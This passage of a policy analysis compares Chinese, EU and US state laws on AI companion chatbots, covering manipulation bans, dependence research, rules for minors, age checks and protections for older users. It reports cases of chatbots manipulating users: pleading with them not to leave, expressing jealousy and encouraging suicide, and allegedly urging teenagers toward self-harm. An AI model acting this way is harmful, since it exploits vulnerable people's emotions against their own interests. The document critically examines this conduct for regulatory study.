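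These lists are easier to apply than a ban on "emotional traps". An auditor can create a test account, say goodbye 100 times and count the replies that express distress. But some items are vague. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* points out that Washington does not define "excessive praise" and that its ban on prompts to return could cover an ordinary reminder to continue a conversation. Oregon does not define its phrase about emotional dependence either.

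California's SB 243 has no such list. According to Xin, the version that Senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2025 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to avoid giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of chatbot addiction to justify government intervention, and legislators removed the clause. From July 2027, California's SB 1119 will prohibit some engagement techniques for children.

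American law also makes wider bans risky. Xin cites *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case on social media, as a sign that courts may protect design choices as free speech. A ban on companions expressing sadness to adults would restrict speech that some of those adults may have chosen the product for. Legislators can defend limits for children more easily, which probably helps explain why adults in Oregon and Washington have no protection from a companion that begs them to stay.

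### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1) of the EU's AI Act protects adults too, but a violation requires much more than a manipulative message. A companion might, for example, answer every goodnight by pleading that it will be frightened and alone, and the user might usually stay.

Point (a) first requires a *technique* that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The European Commission issued guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* describes the guidelines as non-binding. According to the law firm Freshfields, they treat a technique as purposefully manipulative if its design or objective aim is to influence or control behaviour, while incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban. The guidelines' example of deception is a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative with a synthetic voice.

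The pleading companion probably meets this first condition, because its replies put pressure on users just as they try to leave. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate. The provider would therefore have a weak defence if it argued that nobody wrote the lines and that the model learned them because they kept people online.

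The second condition is *distortion of behaviour*. The technique must have the aim or effect of appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. De Freitas's experiments help to show that people stay longer, but a person who stays out of annoyance or curiosity may still understand the choice. A companion that pleaded every night for months with someone who had come to feel responsible for it would be a stronger case.

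The last condition, that the technique causes *significant harm* or is reasonably likely to, is the hardest to meet. A breakdown or self-harm would be enough, but twenty minutes of lost sleep would not. Xin recounts an extreme case in which a Belgian man in his thirties killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of intensive conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. The chatbot had expressed jealousy towards his wife and encouraged his suicidal thinking. Even in this case, a regulator would have to separate the technique's effect from the man's existing despair about the climate.

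Point (b) prohibits a system from exploiting a vulnerability if it materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It does not require a manipulative technique or an impaired ability to decide. EPR, a European disability network, lists age, disability and a specific socio-economic situation as the vulnerabilities that count. A child, a frail old person or someone with a disabling mental illness could therefore qualify.

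In its guidelines, the Commission reasons that loneliness is not in itself a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may still fall under point (a). This reasoning excludes the condition that companion apps most obviously serve. A company that targets recently divorced adults would have to be judged under the stricter manipulation test in point (a).

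One plea to stay would therefore almost certainly be lawful under Article 5, but a long campaign of pleas that predictably drove a fragile user towards serious harm could be unlawful. Washington will prohibit operators from using the same plea with a minor, without requiring proof of harm, and China prohibits it for every user if it obstructs their exit.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act could fill part of this gap for adults in Europe. The Commission proposed it on 11 November 2026, and it will have no legal force until Parliament and the Council agree on a text. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 10 would prohibit all traders from running online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Similar wording in the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms, so it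 does not cover many companion apps.

Unlike the AI Act's ban, Article 10 does not require significant harm. If a companion pleads with a user not to cancel a subscription, the effect on the user's economic behaviour could be enough. It is less clear whether staying in a free conversation counts as economic behaviour, although the company may earn advertising revenue from the extra time.

The proposal also takes a broader view of vulnerability. Besides age, disability and credulity, it includes a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement, wording the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already uses for aggressive sales practices. A recent bereavement could qualify, but ordinary loneliness probably would not.

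Certain deceptive designs would always be unlawful, and the Commission could add to the list of banned designs without a new law. It could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU.

The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act covers addictive features as well as manipulation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of its ideas but question its scope and coherence. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, credits the Commission with serious work but objects that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. She works for European Digital Rights, which has campaigned for stricter rules. The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost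 time, but that total covers all kinds of online trade.

During the consultation, some respondents wanted a more specific ban. EUObserver's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* calls AI companions with advertising models that reward addiction a clear candidate for prohibition. Such a ban would target a company's reason for wanting more of a user's time, and a regulator could check its income more easily than its intentions. The ban would not affect subscription apps, which also profit when users feel unable to leave.

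### Reading users' emotions

China and the EU differ most sharply on whether a provider should examine how a user feels. China's draft required this, and the final measures still make it hard to avoid, because providers must identify safety risks, respond to extreme emotional swings, and show a pop-up when a user seems dependent or addicted. China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026), reported on the day the rules took effect that they required platforms to detect emotional distress.

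The EU's AI Act treats emotion recognition as a risk in itself. It largely bans the practice in workplaces and schools and classifies it as high-risk elsewhere. Once the high-risk rules apply, they will bring duties such as risk management and human oversight. Deployers must also tell people exposed to an emotion recognition system that it is in use.

Because the Act's definition is limited to biometric data, the conflict mainly affects companions that analyse a voice or face. A voice companion could listen for despair in a user's tone to comply with the Chinese rules, but in Europe the same feature would be classed as high-risk and need a notice.

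These rules do not cover text companions, but European data protection law still applies to them. A record that a named user is suicidal or psychologically dependent will often be health data, which a provider may process only on narrow grounds such as explicit consent. The provider could ask for consent at sign-up, but consent must be freely given and specific, and a user who refuses should not lose access without good reason.

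Dong and Wang note Europe's caution but argue that China needs no general restriction on emotional AI. They would go further than the final measures by having providers assess users before allowing them to open high-risk features, such as a customised partner or highly immersive role-play. Providers would use questionnaires, users' behaviour and any medical records users offered. They would then limit features for people at high risk and reassess them if their behaviour changed.

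This proposal is modeled on the suitability test that banks use to check how much money a client can afford to lose before selling them risky investments. Under Dong and Wang's safeguards, providers could not use the results for pricing or commercial profiling, and users could contest them before a human reviewer. But the test would still give a companion company a psychological profile of each user, including their fears, with the information it would need to exploit their weaknesses.

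Providers cannot warn dependent users if they are barred from looking for dependence, but requiring them to look means collecting intimate information about everyone, including the many users who are not dependent. A reasonable compromise would allow the analysis only for safety, keep the result separate from the systems that choose replies and sell subscriptions, and delete it soon afterwards. The Chinese measures protect conversation data but do not require this separation.

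### Whether companions make people dependent

Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran the largest early trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants got a text version, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages.

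How much people chose to use the chatbot mattered more than which version they were assigned. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, and they showed more problematic use.

This trial doesn't show that chatbots cause loneliness, though it is often cited as proof that they do. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked more. There was also no group without a chatbot. The trial used ChatGPT, which is a general assistant, and a companion app with a romantic character might have stronger effects.

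In a newer set of trials, *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user, a behaviour companion apps are known for, and tested the versions on 3,532 people. Relationship-seeking behaviour increased signs of attachment, while a month of emotional conversations brought no clear benefit to participants' psychological and social health. These trials are better evidence against relationship-seeking design than the MIT trial because the researchers controlled that behaviour.

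In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues reported that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a further study, participants used a companion daily for a week and felt less lonely after each session. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the effect.

These findings can all be true, since a conversation may relieve loneliness tonight but make someone more likely to turn to the companion instead of a friend tomorrow. The studies of benefit lasted minutes or days, while dependence may take months to develop. The results also suggest that a general ban on emotional companions would take something useful from people who have few alternatives. There is stronger evidence against particular tactics, such as making users feel guilty for leaving, and a companion can comfort people without using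 them.

### What would count as measurable dependence

A Chinese provider must act on signs of excessive dependence but has no official measure of it. Hours of use are the easiest thing to count and the least informative, as the novelist and the widow show. A better measure would combine several signs that persist for some weeks:

- The user is distressed when the companion is unavailable.
- The user has tried to cut down and failed.
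- The user is giving up contact with people, sleep or work for the companion.
- The user has stopped turning to anyone else for comfort.

Researchers can already ask users about most of these concepts. Fang and colleagues used separate questionnaires for emotional dependence, problematic use, loneliness and social contact, which shows that researchers can distinguish between them. They used the scores to compare groups, but nobody has established a score above which a companion user needs an intervention. A cut-off borrowed from research on human relationships or gaming might be wrong for chatbots.

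Usage records could add some evidence, such as users who repeatedly return within minutes of saying goodbye or regularly chat at four in the morning. These signs are also ambiguous, since someone who chats at that hour may work night shifts. A provider that relied on them alone would warn many people who are not dependent.

Regulators could avoid much of this difficulty by having providers test their products instead of diagnosing their users. A provider would randomly assign volunteers a version with or without a feature, such as unprompted messages or pleas to stay, and compare the two groups' dependence scores after two or three months. If the feature raised the scores, the provider would have to remove or justify it. Such a test would give the Chinese ban on inducing dependence a measurable threshold, and European regulators could use the results as evidence of distortion or harm. The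 provider would also study several hundred volunteers instead of monitoring every user's emotions.

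## Children and teenagers

China's limits on manipulation protect users of every age, but both China and the American states add much stricter rules for children. A company can apply those rules only if it knows which users are children, and the laws differ in how much they require it to do to find out.

### Minor mode and parental consent in the draft

Article 12 of the draft required every provider to build a mode for minors and to offer settings such as time limits and periodic reminders of reality. It did not set a specific number of hours, unlike China's video game rules, which since 2021 have let under-18s play online for only one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

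Emotional companionship services had further duties. They needed a guardian's explicit consent before serving anyone under 18, and they had to give the guardian controls for the following:

- receiving alerts about safety risks in real time
- reading a summary of how the child used the service
- blocking particular characters
- limiting the time the child spent
- preventing the child from spending money

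The draft did not define the summary that parents would see. Parents could learn something useful from usage time alone, such as that their daughter spends 40 minutes a day with one character, without intruding on her privacy. A list of topics, however, could reveal that she had asked about contraception.

Providers also had to be able to recognise minors. When the system identified a user as a suspected minor, the provider had to switch the account to minor mode and offer a way to appeal. Children lie about their age, so requiring proof of age before the switch would protect few of them.

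The software also mistakes some adults for children. If an app has 100,000 users, 5% of them minors, and its software recognises 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it will flag 4,500 minors and 4,750 adults. These error rates are invented. Telling adults from minors is hard for companion apps because so many of their users are young adults. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) cites a forecast in which people aged 18 to 24 make up about 65% of the Chinese market. The draft did not specify what proof an adult would need in an appeal, or how quickly the provider had to answer.

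Geopolitechs expressed more concern about the powers the draft gave parents. Article 14 let guardians ask a provider to delete a minor's chat history, with no exception for older teenagers. Geopolitechs gave the example of a 16-year-old who has confided in a virtual companion for years and loses the whole history after a parent sends one email. It also pointed out that a provider handling a 16-year-old's data would have needed consent from both the teenager, under China's privacy law, and the guardian, under the draft.

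### A ban for all minors, and consent only under 14

The final measures are stricter than the draft about virtual relationships and looser about guardian consent. Under Article 14, in City-Yuwa's translation, providers may not offer minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships, even if their parents agree. For all other human-like services, such as study companions, providers need a guardian's consent only if the child is under 14. Chinese privacy law uses the same threshold and treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive.

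It is unclear whether "intimate" covers friendship. The article gives relatives and partners as examples but does not mention friends. A character that calls a lonely 13-year-old its best friend and promises never to leave could be as absorbing as a virtual girlfriend. Regulators could treat such a friendship as an intimate relationship or leave it to the general ban on inducing dependence.

The measures keep minor mode with some changes. Parents must still be able to receive alerts, see an overview of use, block characters and limit spending, but the alerts no longer have to arrive in real time. Providers must also take account of the needs of different age groups, which could allow a 17-year-old more freedom than an 8-year-old. A new item in Article 8 prohibits content for minors that might lead them to copy unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme moods or encourage bad habits, a term the measures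 do not define.

The revised rules require providers to take "effective measures" to identify minors, where the draft required only the ability to do so. But providers now have to switch a user to minor mode only once they have identified the user as a minor, whereas the draft also covered suspected minors. Adults wrongly flagged as minors can still complain. The revised rules also drop the guardian's right to demand deletion of chats, although China's general regulations on protecting minors online still let guardians request deletion of a child's data.

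### The first months of the Chinese ban

Companies went well beyond what the ban required, removing companion features for adults as well as minors. According to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, ByteDance and Alibaba discontinued the companion features of their assistants Doubao and Qianwen on 15 July, the day the measures took effect. Tencent had removed its own on 30 June. Just Security describes users mourning personas they had modelled on dead relatives or partners.

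The final measures allow adults to have virtual partners, so the companies could have kept the feature for adults. They may have removed it for everyone partly to avoid having to separate adults from children. They also had to worry about the vague ban on inducing dependence, which covers adults.

ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app. In minor mode, Maoxiang offers only four characters: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a classical Chinese tutor. None of them is a friend character, so ByteDance has evidently read the ban on intimate relationships broadly.

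However, a child may never enter minor mode. Just Security examined Maoxiang's privacy policy, which ByteDance updated on the day the measures took effect. Under the policy, the platform "may" require age verification, and a user can trigger minor mode by saying they are underage. Otherwise, the user or a guardian decides whether to turn it on. If the app works as its policy describes, a 15-year-old who doesn't disclose their age gets the adult version by default. This seems to fall short of the duty to identify minors by effective measures.

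China can check ages more easily than most countries because apps can verify users through their national ID or phone number, as games already do. Sixth Tone reports that several other chatbot apps began requiring ID verification after users moved to them from Doubao and Qianwen. Minors can still register with an adult's number, and a grandparent's usually works.

Chinese experts had doubts about minor mode before the draft appeared. Liu Xiaochun (刘晓春, 2025), a legal scholar at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, writes in *从限制到调控* that people still question how well it works in practice. Liu argues that minor mode identifies the child, restricts what the account can do and gives parents some tools, but the system receives too little information about the child for these steps to be effective. Liu would use AI to tailor the protection to each child. This would suit a 17-year-old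 better than a choice of four tutors, but the provider would have to learn much more about every child who uses the app.

### How American operators learn a user's age

In the three West Coast states, the age tests that trigger reminders for minors also trigger minors' other protections. California's SB 243 requires actual knowledge that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to ask users their age.

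Oregon's "reason to believe" test is the broadest of the three knowledge standards, according to FPF. If a user mentions ninth-grade homework and a curfew, the operator probably has reason to believe the user is a minor, even if the account lists an adult's birth date.

Washington's law also covers chatbots directed to minors, so an app whose characters are cartoon classmates would have to protect all its users as minors, even if the operator didn't know their ages. A general-purpose assistant that is popular with teenagers would be harder to classify.

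None of these three laws orders an operator to check anyone's age. California's new law comes closer, but still gives operators an alternative.

### Limits on sexual content and romance

Sexual content and romance raise different problems, and SB 243 restricts the first but not the second. It requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from showing known minors sexually explicit images or directly telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct. It does not prohibit a chatbot from acting as a minor's girlfriend within those limits.

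The wording also doesn't stop a character from describing a sexual scene in text, provided it produces no image and doesn't tell the minor to do anything. Oregon's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* goes further by covering statements that "suggest or state" that the minor should engage in sexual conduct. Washington's wording is broader still and covers suggestive dialogue.

Oregon and Washington also restrict simulated romance. Oregon's operators must prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest in underage users, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Washington lists imitating a romantic partnership as a manipulative technique. Both states require reasonable measures, so one affectionate reply that gets past a well-designed filter would not necessarily break the law.

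In China, pornographic content is illegal for adults too, so the ban on virtual partners matters mainly for relationships without sex, though sexual and non-sexual relationships are hard to separate in practice. A product manager at the Chinese developer MiniMax, quoted by Sixth Tone, estimated that 80% of users of its early companion app Glow had suggestive or explicit conversations with the companions they created. MiniMax withdrew Glow from several app stores in April 2023. In June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the company behind another app, Zhumengdao, over suggestive content that harmed minors.

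The Florida lawsuit against Character.AI shows why legislators care about romance as well as sex. A mother alleges that her 14-year-old son fell in love with a character that said it loved him too and urged him to "come home" to it. A filter for explicit images would not have stopped that conversation.

### California's Adam's Law

California's new chatbot law, SB 1119, developed from a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The legislature passed that bill, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of serious harms, such as encouraging self-harm. In his veto message (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025), Newsom argued that such broad restrictions could amount to a total ban for minors, and that minors need to learn to use AI safely.

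The bill's sponsor, the children's media charity Common Sense Media, then joined OpenAI to propose a ballot measure on chatbots, according to a California Assembly analysis. SB 1119 followed, and the Senate gave it final approval by 39 votes to none. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

The statute is called "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to them and offered to draft a suicide note. His father and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both supported the bill. Lecher quotes OpenAI as saying that the law combines strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools".

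In April 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) described California's companion law as the most limited of the three on the West Coast, but SB 1119 will make its rules for children the most detailed of the three.

**Age checks.** One of the two options that the statute, which GovBuddy reproduces, gives operators is to determine each user's age. They first use the signal that California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires phones and app stores to send. The signal contains an age bracket instead of a birth date, and the Act as passed in 2025 relied on the age someone entered when setting up the device. If the signal does not establish the user's age, the operator must use the age determination under a state law on addictive social media feeds.

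The other option is to skip the age check and give every user the children's protections. An adult on such a service would face the children's time limits until the operator actually knew they were not a child. Few companies that make money from adults will choose this option.

By default, a child may chat for up to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. The operator must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The operator must let parents block access completely for a child under 16.

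The two-hour daily limit is easy to evade, because a child who reaches it on one company's app can switch to another's. It probably also covers general assistants, since California defines companion chatbots by their capabilities. A 17-year-old who spends an afternoon revising chemistry with an assistant could therefore reach the limit. A parent can raise it, but a teenager without a linked parent account has no way to extend it.

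Operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child or engaging in sexual material. Parents cannot switch off this requirement, because it is not one of the default settings. The rule concerns romantic interest *in the child*, so a chatbot could still help a teenager write a love story about two other people. The law also bans several techniques for prolonging use, and its list is similar to Washington's.

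If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must either notify a linked parent or give the child a quick connection to a crisis line. The statute allows either response, although Lecher describes it as a requirement to alert parents. The operator may notify the parent only if this does not risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child about the notification. This is a better rule than China's, which requires the provider to contact a guardian or emergency contact and makes no exception for a violent home. If the operator learns that a child has seriously self-harmed or died because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

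Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the operator must assess its risks to children and take reasonable measures against them. An outside auditor must check compliance every two years and before the operator releases a major change that increases the risk. The operator sends a summary to the Attorney General and publishes a shorter one.

The statute contains two versions of the audit section. Which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, became law. Newsom signed AB 1405 the same week, so the shorter version should apply. That version omits the requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury, though that requirement still appears in the official summary of SB 1119.

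Until 2032, the audits cover only operators with at least $500 million in annual revenue. That includes the large companies behind the general assistants but probably excludes most companies that make only companion apps. The audits will start with many of the safer products, since Character.AI and Replika responded to suicidal users far worse than most general assistants did in tests by Liao and colleagues.

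Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent failure that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue, but only over certain duties, such as those on crises, default settings and harmful content. Financial losses must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress.

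Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. According to its history on CalMatters (2026), legislators considered a general duty to ensure that chatbots posed no unreasonable risk to minors, punitive damages for injured children, and an annual public report on the audits. None of these is in the final text.

**Start dates.** The law takes effect in stages:

- On 1 January 2027, the section on age checks should take effect, because it has no later date of its own.
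- On 1 July 2027, the protections for children begin.
- By 1 January 2028, operators that admit children must have tested their safety features with children and parents, and the Attorney General must have set up a system for complaints.
- By 1 January 2029, the larger operators need their first audit.
- From 1 January 2032, smaller operators need audits as well.

The six-month gap between SB 243 and SB 1119 affects rules on sexual content as well as reminders. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's limits on explicit images and suggestions for known minors, apparently from January, but its own rules don't start until July. California's general laws against giving minors obscene material will still apply in between.

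On the same day, Newsom signed a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16. Legislators were evidently less willing to rely on default settings in toys.

### Bills in Congress

The strictest federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. The original version would ban AI companions for everyone under 18 and require companies to do more than ask for a birth date to verify each user's age. It would also make offering a chatbot a crime, with fines of up to $100,000, for anyone who knows or recklessly ignores that the chatbot solicits minors for sexual conduct or encourages them to kill themselves.

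The GUARD Act would go further than the Chinese ban, which covers intimate relationships but leaves other companions available to teenagers. It would also bar teenagers from using a friendly study companion if its maker designed it to simulate friendship.

The House of Representatives passed a broader package on children's online safety, the KIDS Act (HR 7757), in June 2026. In August a Senate committee advanced the CHATBOT Act (S 4407) and the Youth AI Privacy Act (S 4199). None of these bills had become law by early December, and any that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. A dispute over whether federal law should override state rules makes quick agreement harder.

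### Minimum ages in the European Union

In a resolution of 26 November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 across the EU for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent. The resolution passed by 483 votes to 92, with 86 abstentions. It is not binding, since only the Commission can propose EU legislation of this kind.

The EU KIDS Act, with its design rules for chatbots that minors can use, is still before Parliament and the Council.

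For now, the most relevant rule for children is Article 28 of the Digital Services Act. It requires online platforms that minors can use to take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. It also bans advertising based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. But it does not require platforms to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor.

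Many companion apps fall outside Article 28 because it covers only online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store users' content and spread it to the public. An app that offers only private conversations with a chatbot does not meet this definition, but one on which users publish characters for others to try may. Small companies are exempt.

Data protection law has had more practical effect so far. Italy's data protection authority penalised the company behind Replika and, according to Geopolitechs, ordered it to fix its inadequate age verification.

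### A 16-year-old asks for a romantic companion

The table shows whether each law would allow a company to offer a 16-year-old boy a virtual girlfriend who remembers his day and texts him goodnight. It assumes that he has given his real age and that the app meets each law's definition of a companion.

| Law | May the app act as his girlfriend? | Can his parents change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese draft | Yes, with a guardian's explicit consent | Yes, by refusing consent or blocking the character |
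| Chinese final measures | No | No |
| California, SB 243 | Yes, without explicit images or urging him to have sex | No parental controls required |
| California, SB 1119, from 1 July 2027 | No; the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent it | No |
| Oregon, from 1 January 2027 | No; reasonable measures | No |
| Washington, from 1 January 2027 | No; reasonable measures | No |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | No companion of any kind | No |
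| EU law in force | Yes, unless the app exploits his age in a way likely to cause significant harm | No general parental veto |

Parliament's resolution would not change the European answer, because he is already 16. He is also old enough in every member state to consent to an online service's use of his data, where the service relies on consent.

A company might refuse a teenager whatever the law says. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025. According to Just Security, users identified as probably under 18 get a version of ChatGPT designed to reduce romantic and sexual role-play.

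The rules apply differently if the boy claims to be 19. Under SB 243, the operator does not know he is a minor and owes him no extra protection. In Oregon, the operator would have to act once he complained about his tenth-grade maths teacher. In Washington, the same complaint might not amount to actual knowledge that he is a minor. Under SB 1119, the operator may learn his real age from his phone, provided that his parents entered it when they set up the phone. In China, an app that checks ID would detect that he is a minor unless he borrowed an adult's ID.

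### Whether age checks and bans are worth their costs

Civil liberties groups object first to the age checks, which companies must apply to adults as well in order to identify children. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has long argued that this exposes everyone to data breaches and ends anonymous use. The argument is particularly strong for companion apps, where people discuss their sexuality, illnesses and marriages. Blackmailers could exploit a leak that linked real names to such conversations.

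How much an age check intrudes on privacy depends on the method. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, favours a "child flag" that parents set on a device and apps read, so that adults never have to show an ID. California's age signal works similarly. It is much less intrusive than the ID checks that Chinese apps have begun to use, but also easier to fool, since a teenager who sets up his own phone can enter any age. This seems the right compromise for companion apps, because trying to make the check foolproof would require recording everyone's identity, and determined teenagers would still borrow a parent's account.

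In the United States, the First Amendment also protects minors' access to speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify age, but that case concerned material that states may keep from minors. A limit on explicit content for minors therefore has a good chance of surviving in court. A ban on all companions for minors, such as the GUARD Act's, looks more vulnerable because most of what companions write is not obscene.

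The Electronic Frontier Foundation made a related complaint about California's new social media law, which Newsom signed together with SB 1119. According to Lecher, the group argues that the law defines "addictive features" so broadly that it would in effect ban social media for under-16s and cut them off from "essential information and experiences". This objection applies less to SB 1119, which still lets children use chatbots for up to two hours a day.

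The objection about lost support is harder to answer. Just Security cites a study in the medical journal JAMA in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice, and 91.7% of those found it helpful. Users who felt helped did not necessarily get better, and the study included adults. Still, some teenagers have nobody else to ask, and a gay 15-year-old with hostile parents may have good reasons not to link an account to theirs. Geopolitechs made the same point about Chinese teenagers whose only outlet is an AI companion.

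Child-safety groups reply that these products are not a safe source of support. When AB 1064 passed, the head of Common Sense Media, James Steyer, said that three in four teenagers used AI companions and that research clearly showed them to be unsafe for under-18s. Such widespread use makes the danger more urgent, but also means that a ban would affect most American teenagers. The crisis tests support Steyer's concern about companion apps, which referred few suicidal users to help, but not keeping teenagers away from the better general assistants.

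Parents also argue that they cannot supervise this alone. A parent can notice that a child is always on the phone, but not that the child is confiding in a character that claims to love them. When he signed the Californian laws, Newsom similarly said that parents "can't compete with the engineering". According to Just Security, some Chinese parents were relieved when the platforms closed their companion features. Default settings help these families because they work even if the parents never change them.

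A ban on romance addresses much of the parents' concern and takes less away from teenagers than a ban on companions. A teenager would lose the simulated girlfriend but could still talk to a chatbot about loneliness, and SB 1119 expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. The evidence for California's time limits is weaker. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, heavier users fared worse, but the trial could not show that the extra hours were the cause, and it included only adults.

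Any of these rules could also push teenagers towards worse products. According to Just Security, smaller apps kept running in China after the largest platforms closed their companion features. A regulator that wants to protect teenagers would have to check smaller apps first, but California has exempted them from audits until 2032.

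## Older users and imitations of relatives

Older people were the only age group besides children that the Chinese draft singled out. Article 13 required providers to guide older users to name an emergency contact. If an older user's life, health or property came under threat during use, the provider had to notify that contact promptly and offer psychological support or a route to emergency help. The article also prohibited services that simulate an older user's relatives or, in Mayer Brown's translation, "persons in specified relationships".

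The draft did not explain that last phrase, which could have meant a close friend or a carer. "Relatives" is clearer, because China's Civil Code includes spouses in the term. The draft therefore prohibited a chatbot that played a dead husband. It is less clear whether it prohibited an invented grandson for a man without grandchildren, since the character imitates nobody in his family.

The draft did not specify who counted as old. China's law on the rights of older people applies from age 60, but the draft did not mention it. The draft required providers to be able to recognise minors but not older users, so a 75-year-old who gave a false age might still have got a simulated relative.

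### Why the draft banned simulated relatives

The notice that accompanied the draft gave no reason for the ban, but fraud is a likely one. An old man who would refuse to send money to a stranger may send it to a voice that sounds like his grandson's. Article 8 of the draft required providers to have systems against telecom and online fraud. Du Cuilan, a senior official at China's national computer emergency response centre, later called digital humans "highly deceptive and realistic" and warned that they could induce people to spend money, according to Biometric Update's *China’s draft rules on AI ‘virtual humans’ target biometric deepfakes*.

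The drafters may also have worried about isolation and grief. A woman who talks to a simulated daughter every evening may call her real daughter less often, and the daughter may feel less need to visit. Conversations with a simulated dead relative may make the loss harder to accept.

Yet Article 6 encouraged companionship for older people, in a country with more than 300 million people aged 60 or over. The two articles are compatible because a provider could offer older users a companion with its own name and character, but not a copy of someone they loved. This distinction makes sense as a protection against fraud and impersonation, but it does less to prevent dependence, because people also grow attached to invented characters.

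### What remained in the final measures

The five agencies dropped the ban on simulated relatives for older users. Under Article 15 of the final measures, in City-Yuwa's translation, providers must give older people more guidance on healthy use, display safety risks prominently, respond promptly to their questions and requests for help with the service, and protect their legal rights. Latham & Watkins lists "heightened protections" for elderly users among the measures' main features, which somewhat overstates a set of requirements for guidance and warnings.

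Older users still benefit from the emergency contact rule, which now covers everyone. But the draft required an alert when an older user's property was in danger, while the final measures require one only for a major loss. A provider that noticed a pensioner sending small sums to a swindler every week might not have to contact anyone until the total became large. The final text also no longer lists fraud prevention among the management systems a provider needs.

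The revised Article 6 still promotes companionship for old people and adds support for "specific groups". It no longer calls on providers to demonstrate safety and reliability before they expand, only to expand in an orderly way.

Commentators have described the resulting rules without explaining the change. Duan and colleagues say the approach to older users combines encouragement and constraint. Dong and Wang read Article 15 as a response to older people's possible cognitive decline and exposure to emotional manipulation, but do not discuss the deleted ban. In a journal interview that Fudan University republished, Xin describes the ban on virtual relatives only as a protection for minors.

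One possible explanation is that the ban conflicted with the government's wish to develop services for old people. Another is that the CAC decided to deal with the imitation of real people in its separate draft rules on digital humans, which it published on 3 April 2026, a week before the final measures. Neither explanation has documentary support.

Dong and Wang criticize the measures for identifying vulnerable adults by age alone. A healthy 70-year-old gets special protection, while a 40-year-old with an intellectual disability or a serious mental illness does not. They would add mental condition as a criterion, which the Civil Code uses to determine whether an adult can make legally binding decisions.

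Dong and Wang's proposed article would have providers guide such users to name a contact person, and providers would need that person's consent before offering emotional companionship. Dong and Wang insist that the contact should help with decisions and not restrict access, but a consent requirement does restrict access, since a user who named a sister would lose the service if she refused. Requiring providers to inform the contact instead would fit their stated aim better.

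### The draft rules on digital humans

The April draft on "digital virtual humans" covers only figures that simulate human appearance, as the lawyer Xiangxiang Ma notes in *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026). A chatbot with no human appearance would not meet this definition, although Biometric Update equates digital virtual humans with AI chatbots.

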